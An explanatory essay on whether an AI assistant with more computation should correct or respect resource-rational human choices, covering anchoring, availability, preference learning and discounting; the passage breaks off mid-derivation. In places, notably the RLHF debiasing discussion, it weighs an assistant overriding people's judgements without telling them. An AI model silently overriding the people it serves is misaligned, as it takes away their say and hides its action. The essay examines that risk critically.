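# Should an AI with more computation correct or respect resource-rational human choices?

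## Apparent biases and where they come from

People regularly depart from textbook rational choice. They overestimate rare dangers, take small rewards early instead of waiting for larger ones, and plan only a few steps ahead when a longer plan would work better. Psychologists have catalogued dozens of these departures and have often treated them as errors. Research on *resource rationality* offers another explanation for some of them. A person is resource-rational when she makes the best use of her limited time and mental capacity, given her environment. Her choices can still look like mistakes to someone with more time to calculate.

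The difference matters for the design of AI assistants, meaning AI systems that act for or advise a person and can compute more than that person. Such an assistant will often calculate that another choice would serve the person's aims better. It may then *correct* the choice by informing, advising or overriding the person, or *respect* the choice by treating it as evidence of what the person has reason to do and leaving it in place.

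*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a small street map on which Alice follows the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but turns off at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. An identical branch of the shop was nearer to her starting point. Her route therefore looks like a mistake whether she wanted doughnuts, which she could have bought sooner, or the café, which she never reached. Perhaps she gave in to temptation, didn't know about the nearer branch, had seen a notice on the café's door that isn't on the map, or wasn't paying attention. A helpful assistant would respond differently in each case, but it couldn't identify the cause from the route alone.

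### From expected utility to bounded optimality

The standard by which Alice's walk looks wrong is *expected utility*. For each available action, list the outcomes that might follow, multiply the value (the "utility") of each by its probability, and add up:

$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

In the textbook account, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, without counting the effort of calculating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with a bet that has equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility equals money, the bet's expected value is €5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the expected value falls to zero, so the first bet is better.

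A systematic departure from what such a model prescribes is an *apparent bias* until someone has judged whether it is a mistake. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made such departures famous in the 1970s, traced them to *heuristics*, simple decision procedures that use little information or calculation.

Herbert Simon had already argued in the 1950s that the textbook standard was wrong for creatures with limited knowledge and ability to calculate. His example was chess, where fully calculating the best move would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon called his alternative *bounded rationality*. Its best-known procedure is satisficing, in which a person looks through the options until they find one that is good enough.

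Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed the half of Simon's idea that concerns the environment. Their view, called *ecological rationality*, is that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares heuristics to the feeding habits of birds. Where insects sit on plants and few fly, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that catches them in flight, but in other environments it does worse.

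In 1995, two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, gave an exact account of the other half, the limits of the machine. They called a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the environments of interest. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, applied the definition to psychology, proposing that a limited agent should do whatever the best program on its own hardware would do. A person could in principle meet that standard, but not the standard of maximizing expected utility with no allowance for the time and effort of thinking.

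### The best heuristic for a given brain

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, combined these strands in a definition of the best heuristic for a single decision. It is Equation 3 in their article:

$$h^*(s_0,B,E)=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\ \mathbb{E}_{P(\text{result}\mid s_0,h,E,B)}\big[u(\text{result})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{t_h,\rho,\lambda\mid h,s_0,B,E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]$$

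Among the heuristics $h$ that the brain $B$ can run (the set $H_B$), the best is the one that maximizes the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of thinking, in the environment $E$. The starting point $s_0$ consists of what the person observes of the world and what she already believes. The cost of thinking depends on how long the heuristic runs ($t_h$), how much mental capacity it uses ($\rho$), and how valuable that capacity would have been for other tasks ($\lambda$).

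Suppose a shopper can either compare only prices or work out how useful each product would be in every situation in which she might use it. Comparing prices gets her a product worth 9 on average and takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of value, while the thorough evaluation gets her a product worth 10 and takes effort equivalent to 4. Comparing prices is better for her, with a net value of 8 rather than 6. If an assistant that can do the thorough evaluation with almost no effort shops for her, the thorough evaluation is better, with a net value of nearly 10 rather than nearly 9. The shop and her aims are the same, but the best procedure changes because $B$ is different, and most of the dispute about correcting people starts from this change.

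Satisficing can result from the same trade-off. Lieder and Griffiths describe someone who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five, one of which might have been better. Stopping early can still be the best policy available when looking takes time or effort.

Nobody has to solve Equation 3 in her head, which would defeat its purpose. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly done the solving already, and that people just run the resulting rule. But those processes never had complete knowledge of the world either. Equation 4 therefore replaces the true environment with $i$, the information about the environment that direct experience, indirect experience and evolutionary adaptation have supplied:

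$$h^*(s_0,B,i)=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\mid i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{P(\text{result}\mid s_0,h,E,B)}\big[u(\text{result})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{t_h,\rho,\lambda\mid h,s_0,B,E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]\Big]$$

The expression inside the large brackets is Equation 3. The new outer average runs over all the environments the person might be in, each weighted by its probability given $i$. A heuristic can therefore be the best one by Equation 4 and still do badly in her actual environment, if $i$ describes a different one. Lieder and Griffiths do not claim that people reach even this optimum, because the processes that select heuristics are also limited. They present their equations as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for grading human judgement. Whether the equations can also serve as such a standard is a separate dispute.

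### Four sources of an apparent bias

The symbols in the two equations mark places where an apparent bias can arise, and one kind falls outside them.

Suppose the café had closed early and Alice had read the notice before she turned back to the doughnut shop. Then she solved the problem she faced correctly, and her choice looks biased only to an observer whose version of $E$ omits the notice. The notice is an *environmental cause*, a real feature of the person's situation that the standard model left out and that makes the choice sensible.

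Or suppose the map was complete, but Alice failed to think ahead to standing next to fresh doughnuts. Now the explanation lies in $B$. An *internal limit* is a bound on a person's time, memory, attention or calculation, and an AI may not share it.

A third possible source of apparent bias is $i$, because some of the information that shaped human tendencies is very old. A tendency fitted to a past environment that no longer exists is an *ancestral mismatch*. The taste for sugar and fat is a familiar candidate. Lewis and colleagues allow for such mismatches by distinguishing the environment an agent has adapted to from the one in which someone judges its behaviour. Their example is memory. In ordinary life, the chance of needing a piece of information falls over time, so a mind that lets old items fade is well adapted. On a task with different statistics, the same forgetting may look like a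 defect.

The remaining category is plain error, a choice that was not the best available for that brain given the information it had. Plain errors can be hard to tell from biases because their effects don't always scatter at random. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) shows that random noise in recall can produce a systematic bias even in someone who reasons correctly. Suppose an event occurs in 10% of the cases a person remembers, and she misreads one memory in ten, in either direction. She counts nine-tenths of the true cases (9% of the total) and one-tenth of the rest (another 9%), so she estimates 18%. She consistently overestimates how common rare events are, even though she uses no heuristic. Whether to call this plain error or an internal limit depends on whether that brain could have used a more accurate method without too much extra time or effort.

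The psychologist Keith Stanovich examined an earlier set of similar explanations, which critics had offered for supposed demonstrations of human irrationality: momentary slips in performance, tasks beyond human capacity, experimenters who applied the wrong standard, and participants who understood the task differently from the experimenter. Slips correspond to plain error, and tasks beyond human capacity correspond to internal limits. The other two are close to environmental causes, since in both the observer scores the person on a problem she was not solving. Ancestral mismatch has no counterpart among the four.

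One simple rule for an assistant is to respect choices that have an environmental cause and correct choices that come from an internal limit. The first half of the rule makes sense because the notice on the café's door is as real for the assistant as it is for Alice, so a better calculation that included the notice would lead to the same choice. The second half is based on the flip in the shopping example. If a person settles for a rough answer only because a better one takes too much effort, and the assistant can produce the better one easily, she no longer has a reason to settle. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that biases let humans decide quickly, but language models do not work under the same constraints of time and resources, so developers should not unthinkingly pass the biases on to them. The rule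 does not cover ancestral mismatches or plain errors, and it assumes that the assistant can tell the sources apart.

It also presupposes a clear line between the person and her surroundings, which Simon already doubted in 1955, when he wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. An animal's running speed determines which actions are open to it, just as a river does, and he thought limits on calculation could work the same way. Later researchers have drawn the line in different places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one school of modellers treats memory limits as part of the environment, while another treats them as part of the organism, as an adaptive response to the environment.

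Evans and colleagues compare Alice with Beth, who has similar preferences but knows herself better. Beth foresees that she would give in at the doughnut shop, so she walks to the café by a longer route that avoids it. On the map, her detour looks like a mistake. Its cause is her own weakness, so an assistant that followed the simple rule of correcting for internal limits would send her back past the shop, where she would give in. But when Beth plans the walk, her later weakness is a fixed fact, like a closed road. Whether a limit is internal seems to matter less than whether the assistant can remove it when it counts. An assistant can make Beth's slowness at planning irrelevant by planning her route, but it can't resist the doughnuts for her.

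### How a preference learner reads choices

So far the person's aims have been given. In practice an assistant often has to work them out from behaviour, and a system that infers what people want from what they choose is a *preference learner*. The usual method runs a model of choice backwards. The designer specifies how likely a person with given preferences would be to act in each possible way. The system then observes what she does and applies Bayes' rule:

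$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is the sequence of observed actions and $\theta$ describes the person, including her preferences and, if the designer has allowed for them, her beliefs and biases. The result depends heavily on $P(a \mid \theta)$, the assumed link between what she wants and what she does.

The most common link in AI research, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the *Boltzmann model*, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. The probability of a choice $c$ rises exponentially with its expected utility:

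$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The "rationality parameter" $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options' expected utilities differ by 1, she picks the better one half the time when $\beta$ is 0, about 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, and about 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 5. The same formula underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Horter and colleagues note that developers typically use one fixed value of $\beta$ for every annotator and comparison.

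For some human failings, it is reasonable to model errors as noise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes someone who must choose between two options that she cannot tell apart. Her errors will look like noise, so a noise term captures them.

When choices are noisy but unbiased, the better of two options is still the likelier choice at any $\beta$ above zero, so a learner that watches long enough can trust the majority. A systematic bias can make the worse option the more frequent choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested learners on simulated people with common biases, such as short-sightedness about the future, and observes that the Boltzmann model does not fit such people at any positive $\beta$. For a learner restricted to it, the Boltzmann model is then a *misspecified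 model*, one that cannot represent the true explanation, and more data will tend to make the learner surer of the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day, wants to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A system that treats his smoking as noisy pursuit of what he values could predict his behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

Evans and colleagues also simulated a diner who eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the vegetarian café once. A learner whose model leaves out temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their own learner, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, which is reasonable after three lunches, and it rises when the learner starts with a lower probability of heavy noise. The same three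 lunches therefore support opposite conclusions depending on which failings the model can represent. When 120 people who had already seen the walker favour the café were shown episodes like Alice's and Beth's, they also gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is evidence about how people explain each other's behaviour, but it can't show that the explanations are true.

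Horter and colleagues showed that a fixed $\beta$ can fail badly in a language model. They used a large set of test questions, each with a keyed answer and a tempting biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They tried four fixed values of $\beta$, and with each one, models trained on these preferences gave the keyed answer less than 2% of the time. They then had a second language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered $\beta$ for those that seemed likely to. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training.

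This is convincing evidence that one noise setting cannot absorb a systematic bias, but it is weaker support for correcting people. Every question had an answer key, so the departures were already known to be mistakes. Outside such a test, the second model can at most detect an *apparent* bias. An annotator may have a *hidden rationale*, a good reason for a choice that the assistant's model does not contain, and the method could then give her judgement less weight along with the careless ones. She would not be told, so the method is closer to overriding her than to advising her. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and answer that they reinterpret people only where long-running psychological experiments have found less rational choices. But later researchers have challenged whether several of the biases on their list, including the gambler's fallacy, are errors.

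Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider resource rationality itself a better model of choice. A designer who lists known biases will miss some, and if the system instead learns biases freely, very different combinations of wants and failings can explain the same behaviour. Assuming that people make sensible use of limited resources narrows the possible explanations. It also gives the learner reason to put more weight on decisions that people thought about for a long time. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) explained why such a model is desirable in the most powerful systems. An observer with vast computing power who treated human behaviour as nearly optimal might conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they don't much want a cure.

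### More computation and more information

Under the simple rule, the assistant's advantage is in computation, which is easily confused with knowing better. More computation lets the assistant work out more of what follows from the information it already has, but doesn't give it any information it couldn't have derived from that.

In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. She lacks only computation, since the definition of π already fixes the digit. Expected utility theory, strictly applied, would require her to calculate it even if the calculation cost more than the prize. An assistant with a fast processor can tell her the digit. Chess players also lack computation rather than facts, since both can see the whole board.

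The historian of science Peter Galison gave an example of the opposite case in the discussion after Griffiths's talk. Griffiths had used the fear of sharks as an example of an overestimated danger. Galison replied that members of his family had recently gone swimming near a spot where a shark had attacked someone two days before, and that there were seals in the water. Shark attacks are very rare in general, but the chance of one on that day at that beach was higher. An assistant with only the general statistics and any amount of processing power could compute the average risk precisely and still be wrong about this swim, because it wouldn't know about the recent attack or the seals.

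In the notation of Equation 3, extra computation changes $B$: more procedures become available, and each takes less time and effort. Extra information changes $s_0$, the observations and beliefs from which any procedure starts. Lieder and Griffiths make a related distinction between the effort of collecting information, such as visiting several shops to learn their prices, and the effort of thinking about the prices once one has them. An assistant can have far more computation than a person but less information, or the reverse. It may know the prices at a hundred shops that she has never visited, in which case telling her the prices could be all the correction she needs, because her own quick comparison will then be enough. Or it may have only a street map and a great deal of processing power, while Alice is standing in front of the café and can read the notice on the door.

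## Estimates and risks judged from a few mental samples

Estimating a number is the simplest setting for asking whether an assistant should correct people, because there is usually a right answer and someone with more time to think would usually get closer to it. If any apparent biases come from internal limits that an AI doesn't share, biases in estimation should.

The best-known error of this kind is *anchoring*, in which people's estimates lean towards a number they were just thinking about, even if it is irrelevant. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, in which participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 65 or 10. They judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45% among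 people who had seen 65 and 25% among people who had seen 10.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people make estimates by starting from an initial value, the anchor, and adjusting it, but stop before reaching the correct value. Whether stopping there is a mistake depends on how much time and effort further adjustment would have taken.

### When to stop adjusting

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) tests a model in which a person makes the number of adjustments that minimizes the total penalty for error and time spent.

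Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, where water freezes, knowing that the answer is lower but not by how much. In the model, she considers a small random change to her current figure, up or down. If the new figure seems more plausible, she adopts it. If it seems less plausible, she adopts it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the old figure, so a figure half as plausible has a 50% chance. She then repeats the process from whichever figure she now holds. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from probability distributions that are too complicated to calculate directly.

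The occasional steps in the wrong direction make the procedure correct in the long run. After enough steps, her estimate is a fair sample from everything she believes about vodka, wherever she started. An illustration in Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* shows three such chains, which start from a low, a medium and a high anchor and agree after 250 adjustments. The best number of adjustments is far smaller when the time they take is also counted, and at that point each chain is still biased towards its own anchor.

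A simplified example, with invented numbers and no random detours, shows how the stopping point moves. An estimate starts at a distance $D$ from the right answer, and each step multiplies the remaining error by $r$. Each step also costs $c$, in the same units as the error. After $n$ steps the total cost is

$$D\,r^n + c\,n$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives the error that remains at the best stopping point:

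$$D\,r^{n^*} = \frac{c}{\ln(1/r)}$$

Let $D$ be 100, $r$ be 0.8 and $c$ be 1. The first step reduces the error by 20, the fourteenth reduces it by 1.1, and a fifteenth would reduce it by 0.9, which is less than $c$. So the person should stop after about 14 steps and accept an error of about 4.4. She could go on to 35 steps and be almost exactly right, but her total (the error plus $c$ for each step) would rise from about 18 to about 35.

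If the penalty per step in Equation 3 is only 0.01 for the assistant, its best stopping point is about 35 steps, with an error of about 0.045. The penalty per step is a hundredth of the person's, and so is the remaining error, though the assistant takes only two and a half times as many steps. This is the best argument for correction in this area, because the assistant can improve the person's answer for almost no penalty even though she was right to stop where she did.

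The example leaves out that people don't know how far from the truth they started. In the full model, a person chooses a number of steps that works well on average for problems of that kind. After fourteen steps, 4.4% of the starting distance remains, which is 4.4 if she started 100 away and 44 if she started 1,000 away. The bias should therefore grow linearly with the distance between the anchor and the truth, at a rate that depends on how heavily time and error are penalized.

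### Predicting when a bus will leave

Lieder and colleagues tested the prediction about costs in two online experiments. Participants read about a commuter such as Jacob, whose first bus leaves at 8:01 on average and second at 8:21. They saw when the bus had left on ten earlier workdays, made five practice predictions, and then predicted twenty departures given the time Jacob reached the stop. A prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent. Depending on the round, each second of thinking cost 0 or 30 points and each unit of error cost 0 or 10. Every participant went through all four combinations. When both charges applied, another second of thought raised the expected score only if it reduced the expected error by more than three units.

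In the first experiment, the researchers gave no anchor to the 24 participants who remained after exclusions, and inferred their starting point from the pattern of their errors. Participants overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, as if they began at about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the correct value. In the second experiment, the researchers first asked the 43 participants who remained after exclusions whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. The table shows how far people moved from their starting point towards the correct value.

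| Charges in the round | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Every comparison matches the model's predictions. In both experiments, people adjusted most when they lost points only for error and least when they lost points only for time. Both effects were statistically significant.

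The absolute percentages are harder to interpret. The correct departure time on each trial was a random draw, so nobody could have known it. Even a perfect forecaster would have predicted a time near the middle of the likely range, overestimating the short delays and underestimating the long ones. The 41% therefore reflects both any anchoring and ordinary uncertainty about buses. The differences between rounds don't have this problem, because the researchers varied the spread of the delays independently of the charges.

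Two other results fit the model less well. In the rounds that penalized only time, participants would have earned the most points by clicking anywhere at once, yet they still moved about a fifth of the way to the truth. Perhaps they cared about being right for its own sake. The supplied anchors also had a weak effect. The two buses in Jacob's timetable are 20 minutes apart, but the high anchor raised the average prediction by only about two minutes, from 10.03 to 12.06. That is about a tenth of the gap, whereas the wheel moved estimates by more than a third of the gap between its two numbers.

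Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, argue that the bus task differs so much from the usual anchoring experiments that it is hard to say whether it shows anchoring. They ran four studies with 898 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. If people stop adjusting because time runs out, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

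The four studies don't provide equally strong evidence. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, with either two minutes for the whole list of 30 or unlimited time. The people with two minutes took a median of 124 seconds, compared with 266 for the others, but most of them got through only 12 to 17 rivers, while nearly everyone with unlimited time did all 30. The hurried group therefore spent about as long on each river as the other group, and didn't report feeling more pressure. In a second study, 60 people judged how many times the letter "b" appeared in a grid. Anchors had no detectable effect, so the study couldn't show whether time pressure strengthens anchoring. A third study, on distances between cities, found anchoring only in some of its analyses.

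In the remaining study, which is hard to dismiss, 368 participants answered standard anchoring questions, such as how tall the tallest redwood is. Those with a time limit took 4.2 seconds on average, and the others took 9.9. The anchors had a large effect, but it was not significantly larger in the group with a time limit.

Röseler and colleagues set out to test an older version of the theory, in which people move steadily in one direction until they reach a plausible number. The model in the bus experiments allows steps backwards, but it too implies that less time should leave more bias, so the redwood result counts against it as an account of ordinary anchoring. A defender of the model could point out that participants earned nothing for accuracy, so they may have stopped refining their answers early whether or not they had a time limit. They had also seen the anchor for five seconds before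 the clock started. Röseler and colleagues concede that no experiment can rule out an adjustment process that finishes very quickly.

Lieder also says the model explains why mental load, alcohol and time pressure strengthen anchoring. The support for this is weaker than it was, because in 2022 Röseler and a different group of co-authors reported failing to replicate some of the findings about what makes anchoring stronger or weaker. People clearly trade accuracy for time when an experimenter penalizes both errors and delay, but it is much less certain that the same trade-off explains the wheel result.

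### Why extreme outcomes come to mind

When people judge risks, they seem to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to imagine, which psychologists call the *availability bias*. For example, 38% of Americans said the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas (cited in a 2016 talk by Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*).

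Calculating an expected utility exactly requires considering every possible outcome, but a person can estimate it by imagining a few outcomes and averaging their utilities. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, argue that if she can imagine only a few, she should imagine extreme ones more often than they occur.

A bet with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining 20 is worth +9.8 on average. Suppose someone judges it by imagining ten outcomes, drawn at random with their real probabilities. About 90% of the time, she never thinks of the loss, and the bet looks like a sure gain of 20. The rest of the time, she imagines the loss at least once, and her average falls to −82 or lower. Her estimate is never close to 9.8. If the loss were 3,000, the bet would lose 10.2 on average, but it would still look like a sure gain to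 her about 90% of the time.

The remedy that Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu propose is *utility-weighted sampling*. A person imagines outcome $o$ with a probability

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\lvert u(o)-\bar{u}\rvert$$

where $p(o)$ is the outcome's real probability, $u(o)$ is its utility, and $\bar{u}$ is the average utility of what she has experienced before. If $\bar{u}$ is zero, each outcome's share is its probability times its size. The loss gets 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the gain gets 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the loss is the first thing she thinks of about 34% of the time, although it happens 1% of the time.

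If she did nothing else, the bet would look terrible. So in the second half of the method, when she averages the outcomes she has imagined, she gives less weight to those she over-represented more. Here the loss gets a weight of 1/1,000 and the gain a weight of 1/20. If she imagines one of each, the weighted average is 0, whereas a plain average would be −490. With ten imagined outcomes, her estimates average about +8, with a standard deviation of about 10 from one attempt to the next, compared with about 32 for ordinary sampling.

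The discount can't remove all of the bias when she imagines very few outcomes. If she imagines only one, there is nothing to average, so a third of the time she concludes that the bet is worth −1,000. With two, her estimates average about −104. In this example, the method has a lower mean squared error than ordinary sampling only if she imagines six or more outcomes. The theory's explanation of why people fear rare disasters depends on the leftover bias, but the example also suggests that the method is least suited to someone who has time to imagine only one or two outcomes.

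Lieder directly tested the theory's prediction that the more extreme an event's utility is, the more people overestimate its frequency, and his data supported it. The model also accounted for twelve other findings about memory, learning and choices between gambles. Lieder's thesis, *Beyond bounded rationality* (2018), compares the model with people's choices on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, where the stakes are high, and in a tournament for predicting choices between gambles.

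The evidence is broad, but extremity and overestimation could be correlated for other reasons. News outlets cover disasters and lottery winners far more than ordinary days, so people may remember more of them even if their minds don't favour extreme events when sampling. Extreme events are also often rare, and random errors in recall are enough to make rare events seem more common, as the previous section explained. An assistant may not need to work out which explanation is right if its only task is to correct the estimate. A traveller who greatly overestimates how many tourists terrorism kills can use the true figure whether her mistake came from mental sampling or news coverage.

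### Supplying the answer

The simple rule from the previous section works well in cases like these, where a fact is at issue. The share of African nations in the United Nations doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and an assistant that knows the figure should state it. The assistant doesn't have to choose between the rival theories of anchoring first. Informing the person, the mildest form of correction, is enough, and she can still decide what to do with the number.

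Even informing people can bias their estimates, because the number an assistant supplies is also an anchor. People will lean towards the truth if the number is right, but they will probably adjust too little away from a wrong one, especially if checking it takes effort. Letting them see the evidence may not prevent this. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR-Based Task* found that anchoring persisted when people in a virtual environment had direct access to the information they needed for an estimate. A careful assistant could ask for the person's estimate before showing its own.

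An AI could also help without giving a number. *Pause before action* applies the adjustment model to people judging whether black squares fill more than half of a grid, and proposes a short wait before answering as an easy way to help. In the model, a wait lets the person take more adjustment steps of her own. But the redwood study found no sign that extra seconds weaken ordinary anchoring, so a pause may do little against it.

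Correcting a judgement of risk requires more from the assistant. It can instantly calculate that the bet is worth +9.8, but only by assuming that losing 1,000 is exactly fifty times as bad as gaining 20 is good. For someone who needs that 1,000 for her rent, the loss might be three times as bad as that. The bet is then worth −10.2 to her, and she is right to refuse it. Her refusal would look the same if she could easily afford the loss but had imagined it too often, so she has to tell the assistant how bad the loss would be. A preference learner that ignored utility-weighted sampling would take every such refusal as evidence of a strong dislike of losses, while one that relied on it too heavily would mistake a justified refusal like hers for a sampling bias.

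Some of the remaining errors don't come from mental limits. When Lieder compared people's choices among gambles with the best strategy available to someone with the same mental limits, he found that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. An assistant has even less reason to leave these errors alone, since they are mistakes even after allowing for the person's limits.

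### Quoted prices and arbitrary prices

Numbers that people meet outside the laboratory usually carry some information, unlike the anchor in the wheel experiment, which everyone could see was worthless. Suppose a buyer inspects a house and values it at £300,000, then learns that the seller is asking £360,000. If she has good reason to think that the asking price is as reliable as her own judgement and rests on different evidence, her best estimate is £330,000. An assistant that diagnosed anchoring and moved her back to £300,000 would discard information. The price is an environmental cause of her higher estimate, as long as the seller had some basis for it.

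Even with more computation, how much weight the number deserves depends on who produced it, what they knew, and whether they gained by exaggerating. Even laboratory anchors can be informative. In the river study, Röseler and colleagues told participants truthfully whether the real length was above or below the anchor, and in the redwood study they presented the anchor as another participant's answer. They note that people may have treated it as advice, and there is no obvious reason why a person in a hurry should give advice more weight. Lieder and colleagues similarly suggest that people in the bus task moved less from supplied anchors than from their own because they may have taken the question as a hint that the answer was near the time it mentioned.

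The examples so far have all had a true quantity to estimate. Biases are harder to identify when people decide what something is worth to them. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn human preferences, describes three cases in which people's behavior looks similar. In the first, people look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for some chocolates, and then name the most they would pay. People with higher digits name higher prices, and almost everyone agrees that this is a bias. In the second, a polite seller and a very rude one sell the same chocolates, and Armstrong expects people to offer the rude seller less. People could disagree about whether this is a bias, because many think manners are a legitimate reason to pay more or less. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other is disgusting.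 People will pay more for the delicious ones, and nobody would call that a bias, because they simply like them more.

In each case one detail changes and the price changes with it. A preference learner given only the prices would have no grounds for ignoring the digits and respecting the taste. Armstrong suggests using the models that people have of themselves and each other, since people agree so widely about which changes are reasonable. This seems right for the digits and the taste, where an assistant could rely on the consensus. It helps less with the rude seller, where people disagree, and an assistant that "corrected" the price would be taking a side on what matters in a purchase. The last two cases are also thought experiments, and Armstrong predicted people's reactions without testing them.

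Even in the first case, a person who agrees that the digits shouldn't affect her price may not know what the price should have been without them. The adjustment model assumes that she has considered beliefs about the quantity to adjust towards. That is reasonable for the vodka question, but there may be no price she would settle on for a box of chocolates she has never tasted, however long she thought.

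The economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2003 that many valuations are like this, and called the pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. People's prices fit together sensibly, but an arbitrary starting number can set their overall level. Röseler and colleagues cite the 2003 study as one of those that made it plain to participants that the anchor was random. In an invented example, a person given a low starting number might offer $10 for an ordinary wine and $15 for a better one, while on another day, after a higher starting number, she might offer $30 and $45. Her prices on both days show that she prefers the better wine, but not what either bottle is worth to her.

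If Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec are right, then for some purchases the buyer has no underlying valuation that an assistant could correct her answer toward. The assistant could average her answers over many different anchors, and the result would look precise, but the assistant would have created that number. Her valuation may also be vague without being completely arbitrary. She might have no exact price in mind for the ordinary wine and still be sure that $200 is too much. An assistant could then reasonably question an offer of $200 but would have no basis for moving her from $30 to $20.

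The AI could still tell her that the shop next door sells the same bottle for $12. That is new information, and it gives her a good reason to pay less here, however much she values the wine. The AI could also rely on her preference for the better wine, which was the same on both days. But if it first asks whether she would pay $40, the question may set her price, and her answer will then be poor evidence of what she wanted before it asked.

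## Taking a smaller reward now instead of a larger one later

Choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later can have several plausible explanations. Suppose an employer offers an employee a short holiday now or a longer one in a year. The short holiday would do her 70 units of good when she took it and the longer one 100, but she chooses the short one. She may doubt that the longer one will ever happen, be unable to picture how good it would be, or care more about this year than next. An assistant should give different advice in each case, but it can't tell from her choice alone which case it is.

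### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

To *discount* a reward is to count it for less because it comes later. In *exponential discounting*, the standard model in economics, each month of delay removes the same fraction of the value, so a reward $V$ that arrives after a delay $t$ is worth $Ve^{-rt}$ today. Many experiments fit a different curve better, as Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, report. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the reward is worth

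$$\frac{V}{1+kt}$$

and each extra month matters less the further away it is. If $k$ is 0.05 a month, the longer holiday is worth 100/1.6 = 62.5 today, which is less than 70.

An exponential discounter with a rate of about 3.9% a month would also value the longer trip at 62.5. The two models predict different choices when both trips are further away, say 24 months for the short trip and 36 for the longer one. The exponential discounter still prefers the short trip, because only the gap between the dates affects her comparison. The hyperbolic discounter values the short trip at 31.8 and the longer one at 35.7, so she plans to wait for the longer one. When the short trip is eight months away, she values both at 50, and after that she prefers the short one. This change of mind, with no change in the rewards, is a *preference reversal*. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who would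 take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

Steep discounting often goes with smoking, heavy drinking and credit card debt, according to Story and colleagues. But a hyperbolic discount curve is not necessarily a sign of weak self-control, because a person with no self-control problem, who cares about next year as much as today, can produce one in at least two ways.

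### A reward that may vanish

The company might close before the longer holiday, or the manager who promised it might leave. Let $\lambda$ be the *hazard rate*, the chance per month of losing the reward if it hasn't already been lost. If $\lambda$ is constant and she knows its value, she should discount exponentially, because the reward survives for $t$ months with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered someone who faces a constant rate but doesn't know what it is. Suppose her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, so that she thinks low rates more likely than high ones:

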